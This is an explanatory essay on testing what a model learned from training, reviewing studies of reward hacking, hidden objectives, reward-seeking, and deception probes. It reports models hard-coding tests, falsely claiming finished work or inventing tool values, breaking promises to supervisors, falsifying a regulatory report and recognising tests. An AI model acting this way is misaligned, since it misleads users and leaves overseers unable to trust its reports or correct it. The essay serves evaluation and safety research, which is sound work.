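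A more serious problem is that the specific prompt produced far more hacking before training, so the model had less left to learn. To see how much this could matter, we can measure the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of hacking. Suppose, for illustration, that training raises p to 99 per cent under either prompt, that the model initially hacks 1 per cent of the time under ordinary prompts, and that half of this change carries over to them.

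| Training prompt | Hacking before training | Change in log-odds | Hacking afterwards, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 7.5 | 30% |
| Specific | 80% | 3.2 | 5% |

In the calculation, the two prompts differ only in where they start, and this still produces a large gap. The researchers consider this difference the most obvious explanation, although they show six of their 95 runs that don't fit it.

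The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that naming an instance helped to confine it to the training prompt. It doesn't show why the general name did worse. The model may not count hard-coding as reward hacking, in which case it has learned to apply the term to too few cases. Or it may count hard-coding as reward hacking but fail to notice the opportunity, or be reluctant to cheat when asked. A developer could check the first possibility by asking the model to classify examples of hard-coding, and could remove the difference in starting points by choosing a general and a specific prompt that produce equal amounts of hacking before training.

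A prompt can also be partly general and partly specific. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a prompt with a list that includes a worked example of ending a program before its tests run, followed by the instruction "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". Because this prompt both names the property and gives examples of it, it might affect more cases than a bare instruction to hard-code.

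The same researchers tried giving Llama a motive instead of an instruction, using documents about an AI that wants a high score only until someone tells it that it already has one. With the documents alone, the model hacked about as often in tests as in training, nearly 100 per cent of the time. Adding 200 worked examples before the reinforcement learning lowered this to about 10 per cent. The examples showed hard-coding, the same hack that the model later met, so even this result depended on knowing in advance which hack to cover.

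A specific prompt works best when the developer already knows the hack, but a developer who knows the hack can usually detect it and withhold the reward, so the prompt is least necessary in those cases. The same is true of candour, because anyone who thinks to write "report missing input files" in a specification could also add a job with a missing file to the training set.

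## Testing behaviour on instances kept out of training

Once a developer adds a job with a missing file to the training set, they can no longer use that job to test whether the model would have mentioned a missing file without such training. To find out which property a model has learned, the developer has to keep some cases out of training, and which cases they choose matters more than how many.

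An ordinary test set is a poor way to check whether a model has learned cases that its training left out, because researchers usually split their examples at random, so the test contains the same kinds of case as the training. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, studied two neural networks that solved visual puzzles by filling in the last cell of a three-by-three grid of shapes. On 10,000 ordinary test puzzles, the networks got 73 and 89 per cent right. The researchers then wrote puzzles by hand that varied two concepts from the training puzzles. Accuracy fell to 49 and 62 per cent for "sameness", and to 44 and 68 per cent for "progression". The researchers chose variations they expected people to find easy but didn't test any people, so some of the drop may be because the new puzzles were harder.

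### A test for honesty about failed tasks

A better test follows six steps:

1. Write down the intended property and the rival properties that could have earned the same reward.
2. Build cases on which the rivals disagree with the intended property.
3. Keep whole kinds of case out of training, not just single items.
4. Include near misses, which resemble the target cases but lack the property.
5. Have judges settle disputed cases before anyone runs the model.
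6. Run the model several times on each case and report each kind separately.

For the developer with the sales files, the intended property is that the closing report mentions any obstacle that left part of the task undone. At least three simpler rules could have earned the same reward:

- **Crash rule:** admit failure if anything crashed or any test failed along the way.
- **Error-message rule:** admit failure if any tool returned an error.
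- **Blanket rule:** admit some failure in every report. (This earns full reward only if training never penalised a false admission.)

The error-message rule is a serious candidate. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance, and made sure that the tool it consulted never returned a usable value. When the tool reported a server error or a time-out, the model never gave a dishonest answer under a typical operator's prompt. When the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, 45.3 per cent of the answers were dishonest, meaning that the model presented a value it didn't have or made up an excuse. The rate was 8.1 per cent for empty results and 23.3 per cent for garbled ones. A tester who tried only explicit errors would have found a perfectly honest model. (The model may not have recognised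 some of the values as useless, so these figures don't show that it has a different concept of failure.)

The next step is to find cases that separate the rules. The table shows what a model would report under each one.

| Case | Intended property | Crash rule | Error-message rule | Blanket rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program crashes with an error and stays broken | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
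| The third sales file comes back empty, with status "ok" | Failure | Success | Success | Failure |
| A web search times out with an error, but nothing crashes | Failure | Success | Failure | Failure |
| The first attempt crashes with an error and the second works | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| The third file is present and shows that the shop was closed | Success | Success | Success | Failure |

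Only the first row resembles the training jobs, and all four columns match there. Without the last two rows, which are near misses, a model that followed the blanket rule would get a perfect score.

Records of real work can supply further cases. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 69.3 per cent of the unfaithful claims it catalogues overstate what the work achieved, most often because a requirement was left unfinished. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but had put them on a different branch from the one the contributor's request used, an error that no rule about crashes would catch. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a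 misleading report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes separate tests for deception in coding and for a broken search tool.

The wording of the request can also matter. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 tasks that had already failed, in five families such as missing attachments and out-of-date data. Three models falsely claimed success in 85 per cent of their responses when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, but almost never after a neutral request. Each wording was used with different tasks, so the wording may not be the cause. A tester should present the same failure under every wording.

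#### Choosing what to hold out

The developer should train on, say, jobs that crash or time out, and keep every job with a missing or out-of-date input for the test. If some missing-file jobs were used in training and others in the test, a model could pass by learning a habit specific to missing files.

Sethi and colleagues did hold out whole groups, but they were testing instructions and didn't train a model. They used eight subject areas, such as banking or flights, to choose the best of several instructions, and tested it on eight others. This guards against an instruction that works only for banking. But every type of failure appeared in every area, so the split can't show whether honesty extends to a new type of failure. The winning instruction, which required the model to declare whether retrieval had worked before answering, cut dishonest answers from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. It is a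 useful fix, but it also listed most of the tested failures by name, including empty results and redacted values, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have recognised them from a general description.

#### Near misses and disputed cases

Every tool fails in Zhu and colleagues' test, so it has no near misses, which here would be matched tasks in which the tool works. Under a plain prompt, six models falsely claimed success in 22.8 per cent of their responses. Requiring a format with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut this to 0.8 per cent, but a model that always claimed failure would have scored 0 per cent. The researchers also rated whether each response was useful, which catches blanket refusals. They acknowledge that without the matched tasks they can't tell whether the format makes models deny real successes.

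The judges decide which cases count before the run because they might otherwise draw the boundary wherever the model drew it, and the test would then compare M with itself. Zhu and colleagues settled several difficult cases in advance, such as a hedged guess at a number the model never saw. The developer's judges would have to decide whether a missing file counts as a failure if it held only one day's sales out of 365. If they can't agree on a case, they should set it aside and report it separately.

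A judge also needs enough information to tell whether a reply is true. In 336 of Sethi and colleagues' 1,024 items, the query asked for something that the tool was not meant to provide. A model that said so was telling the truth, but an AI judge that had not seen the tool's description would mark the reply as a false excuse. A human annotator checked ten such verdicts and rejected all ten. The researchers based their main results on the other 688 items.

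### Two mistakes from animal research

Psychologists who study whether animals learn concepts have faced similar problems. *Two perils of binary categorization* (Jensen and Altschul, 2015) describes two faults in experiments that train an animal to sort pictures into two groups, such as faces and houses.

They call the first the tailor-made classifier. An animal trained to tell faces from houses needs to find only one difference between them, and that difference may have little to do with faces. The extreme case is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. Testing the animal on new faces and houses doesn't reveal the problem, because the same difference separates those too.

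Jensen and Altschul recommend training on more categories at once, which makes any single trick less useful. They demonstrated such a trick with a simple image classifier. When it had only three categories to choose from, it identified miscellaneous "background" pictures correctly 90 per cent of the time, apparently by elimination. Its accuracy on these pictures fell steadily as the researchers added categories.

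A model trained only on crashes and clean runs can rely on any difference between the two. Training on more kinds of failure would make that harder, but the developer can't test on a kind already used in training. The developer therefore needs enough kinds for both training and testing.

The second fault is that lucky guesses raise the score. With two options, guesses are right half the time, so a subject with 70 per cent accuracy may recognise only 40 per cent of the pictures and guess the rest (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). In Jensen and Altschul's simulation, guessing helped a poor classifier reach 72 per cent. They recommend harder responses, such as matching n pictures to n categories at once. The probability of matching them all correctly by chance is then 1/n!, which is 1 in 2 for two pictures and 1 in 120 for five.

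Suppose half the developer's test cases have a missing file and half are near misses that need no warning. A model that adds "some figures may be incomplete" to every summary scores 50 per cent. If the tester pairs each missing-file case with a near miss and gives credit only when the model gets both right, that model scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25 per cent. The tester can also require the model to identify the missing files. With four files that may each be present or missing, there are 16 possibilities, so a random guess is right about 6 per cent of the time.

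The test materials can give away the answer too. In the original version of the puzzles that Odouard and Mitchell used, the designers had made each wrong option by altering one feature of the right one. A solver could therefore pick the option whose features were most common among the options, and networks that saw only the options scored over 90 per cent. The developer can run a similar check by giving another model only the user's request, without the files, and asking it to guess which member of each pair contains the failure. If the model does better than chance, the requests need rewriting.

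### Rewarding 47 errors and testing five others

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, used kinds of case kept out of training to test whether a language model had learned a general property. A behaviour has this property if reward models score it highly, even if users don't want it.

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, unlike the naturally occurring biases that other teams have found. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, however inappropriate. Another was a preference for Python code that breaks the language's usual naming style. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three stages:

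1. **Reading.** The model trained on 522,670 invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered all 52 errors. On multiple-choice questions about the documents, it then gave the correct answers an average probability of 90 per cent, up from 42 per cent.
2. **Imitation.** The model trained on about 74,000 conversations, in many of which the answers exploited one or more of 47 of the errors. The researchers had generated these answers by telling the model to maximise its reward-model score, and then deleted that instruction. They also removed conversations in which any of the other five errors could have applied.
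3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model earned reward for exploiting the same 47 errors and nothing for exploiting the other five. (This stage also trained it to conceal what it was doing.)

The five held-out errors were preferences for colour words in Spanish answers, compliments in Chinese answers, an extra rhyme about the task after a poem, environmental answers that avoid mentioning climate change, and legal answers that end by telling the user to report crimes to 911.

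Marks and colleagues measured how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity.

| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23 ± 2% | 17 ± 4% |
| After reading | 21 ± 2% | 20 ± 2% |
| After imitation | 33 ± 3% | 34 ± 3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37 ± 2% | 45 ± 3% |

The original model's rates are above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. The held-out rate finished above the trained rate, but the rise within each column is more informative than the difference between them, because the columns average over different behaviours and some are easier to fit into an answer than others. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other sets of five held-out errors, and the held-out rate rose both times.

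#### Errors first described at test time

A second test used preferences that appeared nowhere in training. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour a feature such as code blocks or the word "riveting". It then answered a question about a different article, and the researchers checked whether the answer followed the reported preference.

A suggestible model might adopt any preference it had just read about. As a control, the researchers attributed the same preferences to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. They subtracted the average rate for these four groups from the rate for reward models. The difference was close to zero in the original model and after the reading stage, then rose during the later stages, for a total increase of 11 percentage points over training. By the end, the model's response depended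 on whose preference it was.

### Separating reading from reward

The model acted on five named kinds of case that the researchers had never set out to reward. But it had read about all five, so they were held out only from the reward. The experiment doesn't show that the model could work out for itself what an unfamiliar reward model scores highly, because even at test time it needed an article to supply that information.

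Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the research, slightly overstates its case when it argues that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. One of the 47 trained behaviours was urging users to vote whenever politics came up, which resembles telling them to call 911 whenever law comes up. A model could have learned a general habit of adding irrelevant advice.

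Marks and colleagues ran a control that bears on this. They gave another copy of the model the same later training without the documents, and its held-out rate rose only from 17 to 20 per cent. Resemblance between the behaviours therefore can't explain much of the main result. Together with the earlier figures, this completes a two-by-two comparison of the held-out rates:

| | Before imitation and reinforcement | After imitation and reinforcement |
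|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 17% | 20% |
| With the documents | 20% | 45% |

Reading alone and the later training alone each added 3 points. If the two effects were additive, the result with both would have been 23 per cent. It was 45 per cent, so the model seems to have needed both the information and practice in acting on it.

The 22 points should be treated as a rough figure for three reasons. The researchers put a special tag in front of every document, which made the model less likely to use the contents in ordinary conversation. In a version without the tag, reading alone did raise the rates. The copy that skipped the documents also learned the 47 trained errors less well, so it had a weaker habit to extend.

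The third reason is that some held-out errors may have leaked into training. The researchers checked manually and found a few conversations that contained these errors. When they skipped the imitation stage, the held-out rate still rose, so the leaked conversations weren't necessary for the increase. But the researchers didn't screen responses during reinforcement learning. If a response exploited both a trained error and a held-out one, it would have earned reward for the trained error, and the update would have made both more likely.

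One weakness of the test-time result is that the difference between reward models and the other groups also rose in the copy that had never read the documents, though by less on average. The researchers couldn't explain this rise.

Several further controls would separate what the model got from reading and what it got from reward:

- **Leave the five errors out of the documents.** If the held-out rate then stays near 20 per cent, the learned property covers only errors that the model has read about.
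- **Attribute the five errors to someone else.** Some copies would read that mathematicians, and not reward models, like colour words in Spanish answers. If those copies use just as many colour words, reading about a behaviour is enough. Marks and colleagues used this control only for the preferences they introduced at test time.
- **Reverse the errors.** Half the copies would read that reward models like colour words and half that reward models penalise them. If the model is using the information, the two halves should move in opposite directions.
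- **Reward unrelated behaviours.** After reading the documents, some copies would earn reward for 47 habits that the documents never mention. This would show whether any training in odd habits brings out the five errors.
- **Screen the rewarded responses.** The researchers would discard every response that exploits a held-out error during reinforcement learning.
- **Match the trained performance.** They would compare copies that exploit the 47 trained errors equally often.

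The developer with the sales files could use the same design. They would give one copy of the model a specification that mentions missing inputs and another copy a version that doesn't, then test both before and after rewarding them for reporting crashes. If only the first copy mentions the missing quarter, that reward hasn't taught candour about files in general. None of these comparisons would show why a model behaves as it does. That requires tests that change its beliefs or examine its internal states.

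### The replication and a hidden lesson in the data

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents and holding out five of 51 errors. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. They then wrote 100 prompts for each of five trained errors and the five held-out ones, giving the model an obvious chance to exploit the error in each prompt.

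DPO raised the rates for both the trained and the held-out errors. Imitating only the high-scoring responses raised the rate for the trained errors but lowered the held-out rate below its level after reading. This conflicts with the original experiment, in which imitation raised the held-out rate from 20 to 34 per cent.

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter influenced their results. They removed a conversation if a classifier judged either that a held-out error could apply or that the response had exploited one. The second judgement is probably easier to get right. Suppose a held-out error could apply in 1,000 conversations, and the response exploits it in 200 of them. Suppose also that the classifier catches 80 per cent of the opportunities and 95 per cent of the exploits, and that its mistakes on the two are unrelated. About 160 of the 800 conversations without the exploit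 then survive the filter, but only about two of the 200 with it. In the remaining conversations, the model exploits the error about 1 per cent of the time, down from 20 per cent before filtering, so training the model to imitate them would teach it to stop exploiting the error.

DPO would largely avoid this problem because both responses in a surviving pair usually lack the held-out error. The model then learns nothing about that error from the difference between them, though its general habit of exploiting errors can still grow.

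The developer could easily make the same mistake with the sales files. If a filter removes every conversation in which the model mentions a missing file, but leaves in some where a file was missing and the model said nothing about it, the remaining data will teach the model to stay silent. The developer has to remove every conversation in which a file was missing, whether or not the model mentioned it.

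The test-time result hardly replicated in Llama. It followed new preferences only slightly more often when the article attributed them to reward models, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Two model families have extended a rewarded behaviour to errors described in their training data, but the evidence that the behaviour extends to errors first described in a prompt comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

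### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the developer tests 300 cases drawn at random from ordinary use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a result is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.994 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. (A handy approximation for n clean cases is 3/n.)

That bound applies to the average over ordinary use. If one task in 1,000 has a missing input file, there is a 74 per cent chance (0.999^300) that none of the 300 cases has one. A model that hides every missing file would fail on 0.1 per cent of all tasks, well within the bound. The developer would need about 3,000 random cases for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with a missing file.

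Choosing cases by kind is much more efficient. The developer could use the same 300 cases to test ten kinds of failure, with 30 cases for each. If the model passed them all, the developer could bound the failure rate for each kind only at about 9.5 per cent, but could rule out that the model always hides missing files. If one kind matters most, the developer can use all 300 cases to test it and get the 1 per cent bound for that kind.

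Cases of the same kind also tend to succeed or fail together. Sethi and colleagues therefore treated their 16 subject areas, rather than their 688 queries, as the independent units. Their interval for the 14.1 per cent rate of dishonest answers runs from about 8 to 21 per cent. Treating every query as independent would have given an interval less than half as wide, from roughly 11.5 to 16.7 per cent.

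The same formula works for whole kinds of case. If a tester picks k kinds at random and the model handles all of them correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of kinds it would get wrong is 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Kinds tested, all handled correctly | 95% upper bound on the share of kinds the model gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five held-out kinds are therefore enough to show that a habit extends beyond the rewarded cases, but the habit could still have many exceptions. A person's answers to a few well-chosen questions can establish more if they form a keystone set, but nobody has identified such a set for models. The bounds in the table also assume that the tester drew the kinds at random from a complete list. Nobody has such a list of the ways a task can fail, so the sample leaves out any kind that nobody has thought of.

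## Testing by changing a model's beliefs or examining its internal states

A model could handle every possible kind of failure correctly without having learned candour. It might report a missing file only because it expects its grader to reward the report. Held-out cases don't reveal this, because a capable model can work out what a grader who cares about honesty would want even on a job it has never seen. Such a model would behave differently from a candid one once it believed that nobody was grading it, or that the grader would prefer a finished summary.

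Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A reward-seeking model represents its grader in some way, and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their hand-picked examples, a user asks for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning answered 4.

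Turner's test for a reward optimiser also requires that the model try to influence the reward signal, so reward-seeking is a weaker condition. A reward-seeker may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which describes similar number tasks, concludes that researchers can't yet tell these two motives apart in a real model.

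### Teaching two copies opposite facts

The obvious test is to state in the prompt that the grader and the user want different things, but capable models often recognise that they are being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users preferred. A reward-seeker would also do this if it thought the real grader was checking for loyalty to users.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs with synthetic document fine-tuning, which Marks and colleagues had used to teach a model about invented reward-model errors. They trained each copy of a model on about 9,200 invented articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops (a longer way). The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. None of the documents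 shows an AI following a preference, so neither copy can follow one just by imitating what it has read.

Both copies then do the same coding tasks. The researchers' blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

Here f is a feature of the code, such as using comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G_f means the copy learned that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means it learned that the other authority prefers ¬f. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 25 per cent, the gap is 45 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

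Percentage points understate a change when the rate starts near 0 or 100 per cent, so the researchers also compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate. A rise from 50 to 54 per cent increases the log-odds by 0.16, while a rise from 1 to 5 per cent increases them by 1.65.

### Why one taught belief is not enough

If one copy were taught only that the grader likes comprehensions and another only that the grader likes loops, a model that only wants to please the developer might infer that the developer shares the grader's taste. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and it spoiled their first experiments. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it only that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

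A calculation shows how the second authority helps. Suppose a model uses comprehensions at a rate of 50 + gG + dD per cent. G is +1 if the model believes the grader prefers comprehensions and −1 if it believes the grader prefers loops. D is defined the same way for the developer. The weights g and d measure how much the model cares about each. If the model is taught only a belief about one authority, and that belief transfers completely to the other, D equals G and the difference between the two copies' rates is 2(g + d) percentage points. If each copy is taught opposite beliefs about the grader and the developer, D equals −G and the difference is 2(g − d).

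| Model | g | d | Gap with one taught belief | Gap with opposed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Follows the developer | 0 | 20 | 40 | −40 |
| Follows both equally | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

The second test can distinguish these models, unlike the first, but the bottom row shows that a gap of zero doesn't mean that a model ignores its grader. Reading thousands of documents about comprehensions may by itself make a model write more of them. With opposed beliefs, both copies read about both styles, so this effect should largely cancel.

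### Results from o3's training

Højmark and colleagues tested four snapshots of o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used three neutral features of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late snapshots, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

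The researchers take this contrast as evidence that the model had not just become more responsive to whatever its documents described, but a model that had only become better at absorbing documents could produce the same pattern. In the calculation above, doubling both weights doubles a positive gap but leaves a gap of zero unchanged. The researchers examined better absorption and longer reasoning separately and concluded that neither accounts for the rise. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other main evaluations, and all the snapshots come from a single training run.

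The honesty tests gave more striking results. In these tests, an agent needs a certain tool to finish its task, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each snapshot learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the same facts with the two preferences swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

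| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

A developer who saw only the late copy's results in the third column would think it fairly honest, because it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time. But it had learned that the leadership wanted the task finished, so it wasn't being honest to please them. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

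The late snapshot's learned extension M changed when its beliefs about the rewarded extension G changed. Behaviour on ordinary test cases can't reveal this, because those beliefs stay the same there. The honesty tests still have a loophole, because they set the grader against only the leadership, and a model that cared about users could still have inferred that users side with the grader.

### Checks on models with known dispositions

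Nobody knows in advance whom o3 was trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues also ran the test on models for which they knew the answer. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favoured the authority it was trained to please. For comprehensions, for example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points between the grader and the user, in the grader's favour.

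On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users still had an average gap that slightly favoured the grader over the user. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had been the least effective. That is plausible, and the gaps did move towards the user compared with the original model. But it means that the sign of a single gap is a poor guide to whom a model is trying to please, and that changes between two versions of a model are more reliable.

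A second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi K2.5.

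One advantage of this check is that another organisation trained the models, and another is that the documents never mentioned the particular cheats. But it is less direct than the first check. A model could learn to edit test files as a narrow habit, without any thought of a grader, so we don't know how large the gap should have been.

### Side effects of the teaching

In this test, researchers draw conclusions about the original model from retrained copies, but the retraining can weaken the disposition they want to measure. Before the retraining, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b chose their own authority's option in 67 to 72 per cent of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards they did so in 37 to 46 per cent, though each still chose its own authority's option about three times as often as that of either other authority.

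In the honesty tests, both sets of documents lowered the early snapshot's rate of broken promises well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the discussion of honesty and promises in the documents made the model more honest in general. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes this effect only if it is equally strong in both.

A small gap is also hard to interpret. Models that can state a taught preference when asked may not recall it during a complex task, and the researchers had to revise their training method many times before it worked reliably. If a new model showed no gap, they couldn't tell whether it ignored its grader or had failed to use what it had read. Future models may also notice that the documents are fake. One of the researchers expects that the method might not scale to more capable models for this reason, according to a comment on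 their discussion post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*.

The developer with the sales files could teach one copy of the model that the grader wants missing inputs reported while the developer wants a smooth summary, and teach another copy the reverse. If only the first copy mentions the third file, the model's candour depends on what it believes the grader wants. Both copies would probably become more alert to missing files, though, because the invented preferences are about them.

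### Probes

Researchers can also try to read a model's beliefs with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They record the activity for each response as a long list of numbers h, label the response, and fit a list of weights w so that the score w · h separates responses with different labels.

A probe of a model's internal states can provide evidence that isn't available from its behaviour. If a model's summary doesn't mention a missing file, but a probe detects that the model registered the file as missing, the model probably didn't fail to notice it. But the probe has also learned from a finite set of labelled examples, so researchers have to ask which property it detects.

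Suppose the developer trains a probe for candour on reports about programming jobs. Let c be 1 when a report is candid and m be 1 when it mentions a failed test, and suppose the model's internal activity contains both numbers. If every candid report in the training examples mentions a failed test and no evasive report does, three different probes fit those examples perfectly.

| Weight on c | Weight on m | Candid training report (c = 1, m = 1) | Evasive training report (c = 0, m = 0) | Reports the missing file (c = 1, m = 0) | Mentions a failed test, hides the missing file (c = 0, m = 1) |
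|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last probe has perfect training accuracy but gets both new cases backwards. This is the same ambiguity that let a reward model confuse length with helpfulness. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains the standard check for a cruder fault, in which a probe only memorises words. Researchers give words random labels and see whether the same kind of probe does just as well. That check wouldn't catch the failed-test probe, because it has found a real regularity.

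In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) produced the reversal in a real model. The model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. With allies, the true answer is always the one the game requires, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either.

Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the bit is 1 than to one where it is 0. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One version of Gemma-2-9B had learned from reward to always lie to rivals. On its conversations with rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activity, so a developer who saw only the first score could mistake it for evidence that the model had learned to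 hide the truth from the probe.

The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the mix of conversations may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have found only a stored copy of the prompt. The result still shows that a very low score doesn't prove that the truth is gone from the model's internal activity.

### Honesty probes under changed conditions

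A deception probe can score very well on the data its makers choose but poorly on other data. According to Jayabahu, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in 2025 for a probe trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained this kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. It averaged 0.689, scoring 0.984 on a set in which the prompt told the model to lie but only 0.374 on one in which the model was pressured to deny facts it knew.

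The wording of the training instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in scores, more than anything else the researchers varied. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised it to 0.797, but a developer can't do that with an unknown kind of lie. Probes trained and tested on the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The model's activity therefore contains something that separates honest from deceptive responses in those sets, though it may differ from set to set.

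Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found similarly mixed results in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, including this flattery, so the earlier failures didn't show that the model lacked a general truth signal.

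Later training can also change what a probe detects. Probes trained on factual, logical and similar statements scored 0.74 at identifying flattering lies in the original 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. A probe that works before a round of training therefore needs checking again afterwards.

Good transfer is not conclusive either. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly identified its lies about science and history. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have detected the template of the answers rather than the lies themselves. They tested it on new subjects but not on new answer formats, so the test couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

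### Removing the supposed concept

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers can check whether the model uses it by removing the supposed concept from the model's internal activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, gave an early and clear statement of this test. They worked with image models that sorted pictures of shapes into 18 classes with invented names. A "dax", for example, had smooth ovals in a horizontal row. For such a model to have the concepts behind the names, they required that:

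- changing a relevant feature of the picture changes the label as it should;
- a single detector for, say, "horizontal" also works on classes left out of its training;
- removing one concept from the internal activity leaves the others detectable;
- removing a concept makes the model guess about that concept, without harming its use of the others.

The models largely passed the first three tests but all failed the fourth. After the researchers removed layout, the models should have been right about it only a third of the time, but they were right far more often. Lovering and Pavlick infer that the models used some other part of their activity to choose labels. They also acknowledge that the removal may have failed, because their tool could remove only information that a linear classifier can read. In the main experiments, they removed only the most prominent direction.

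Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows how serious this second possibility is. The usual removal subtracts the probe's direction from the activity:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's weights scaled to length 1. Suppose a model stores a fact y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Removal leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If the model was using the first copy, its behaviour collapses, and if it was using the second, nothing changes. In neither case has the researcher found out whether the model needs y, because y was there all along.

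Jiang trained new probes after such removals in networks that tracked properties such as the depth of nested brackets, and the new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then removed directions one at a time, aiming to continue until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their relative accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. Some of these representations had looked irrelevant in the simpler test. A concept stored in a more complicated form could still survive the full procedure.

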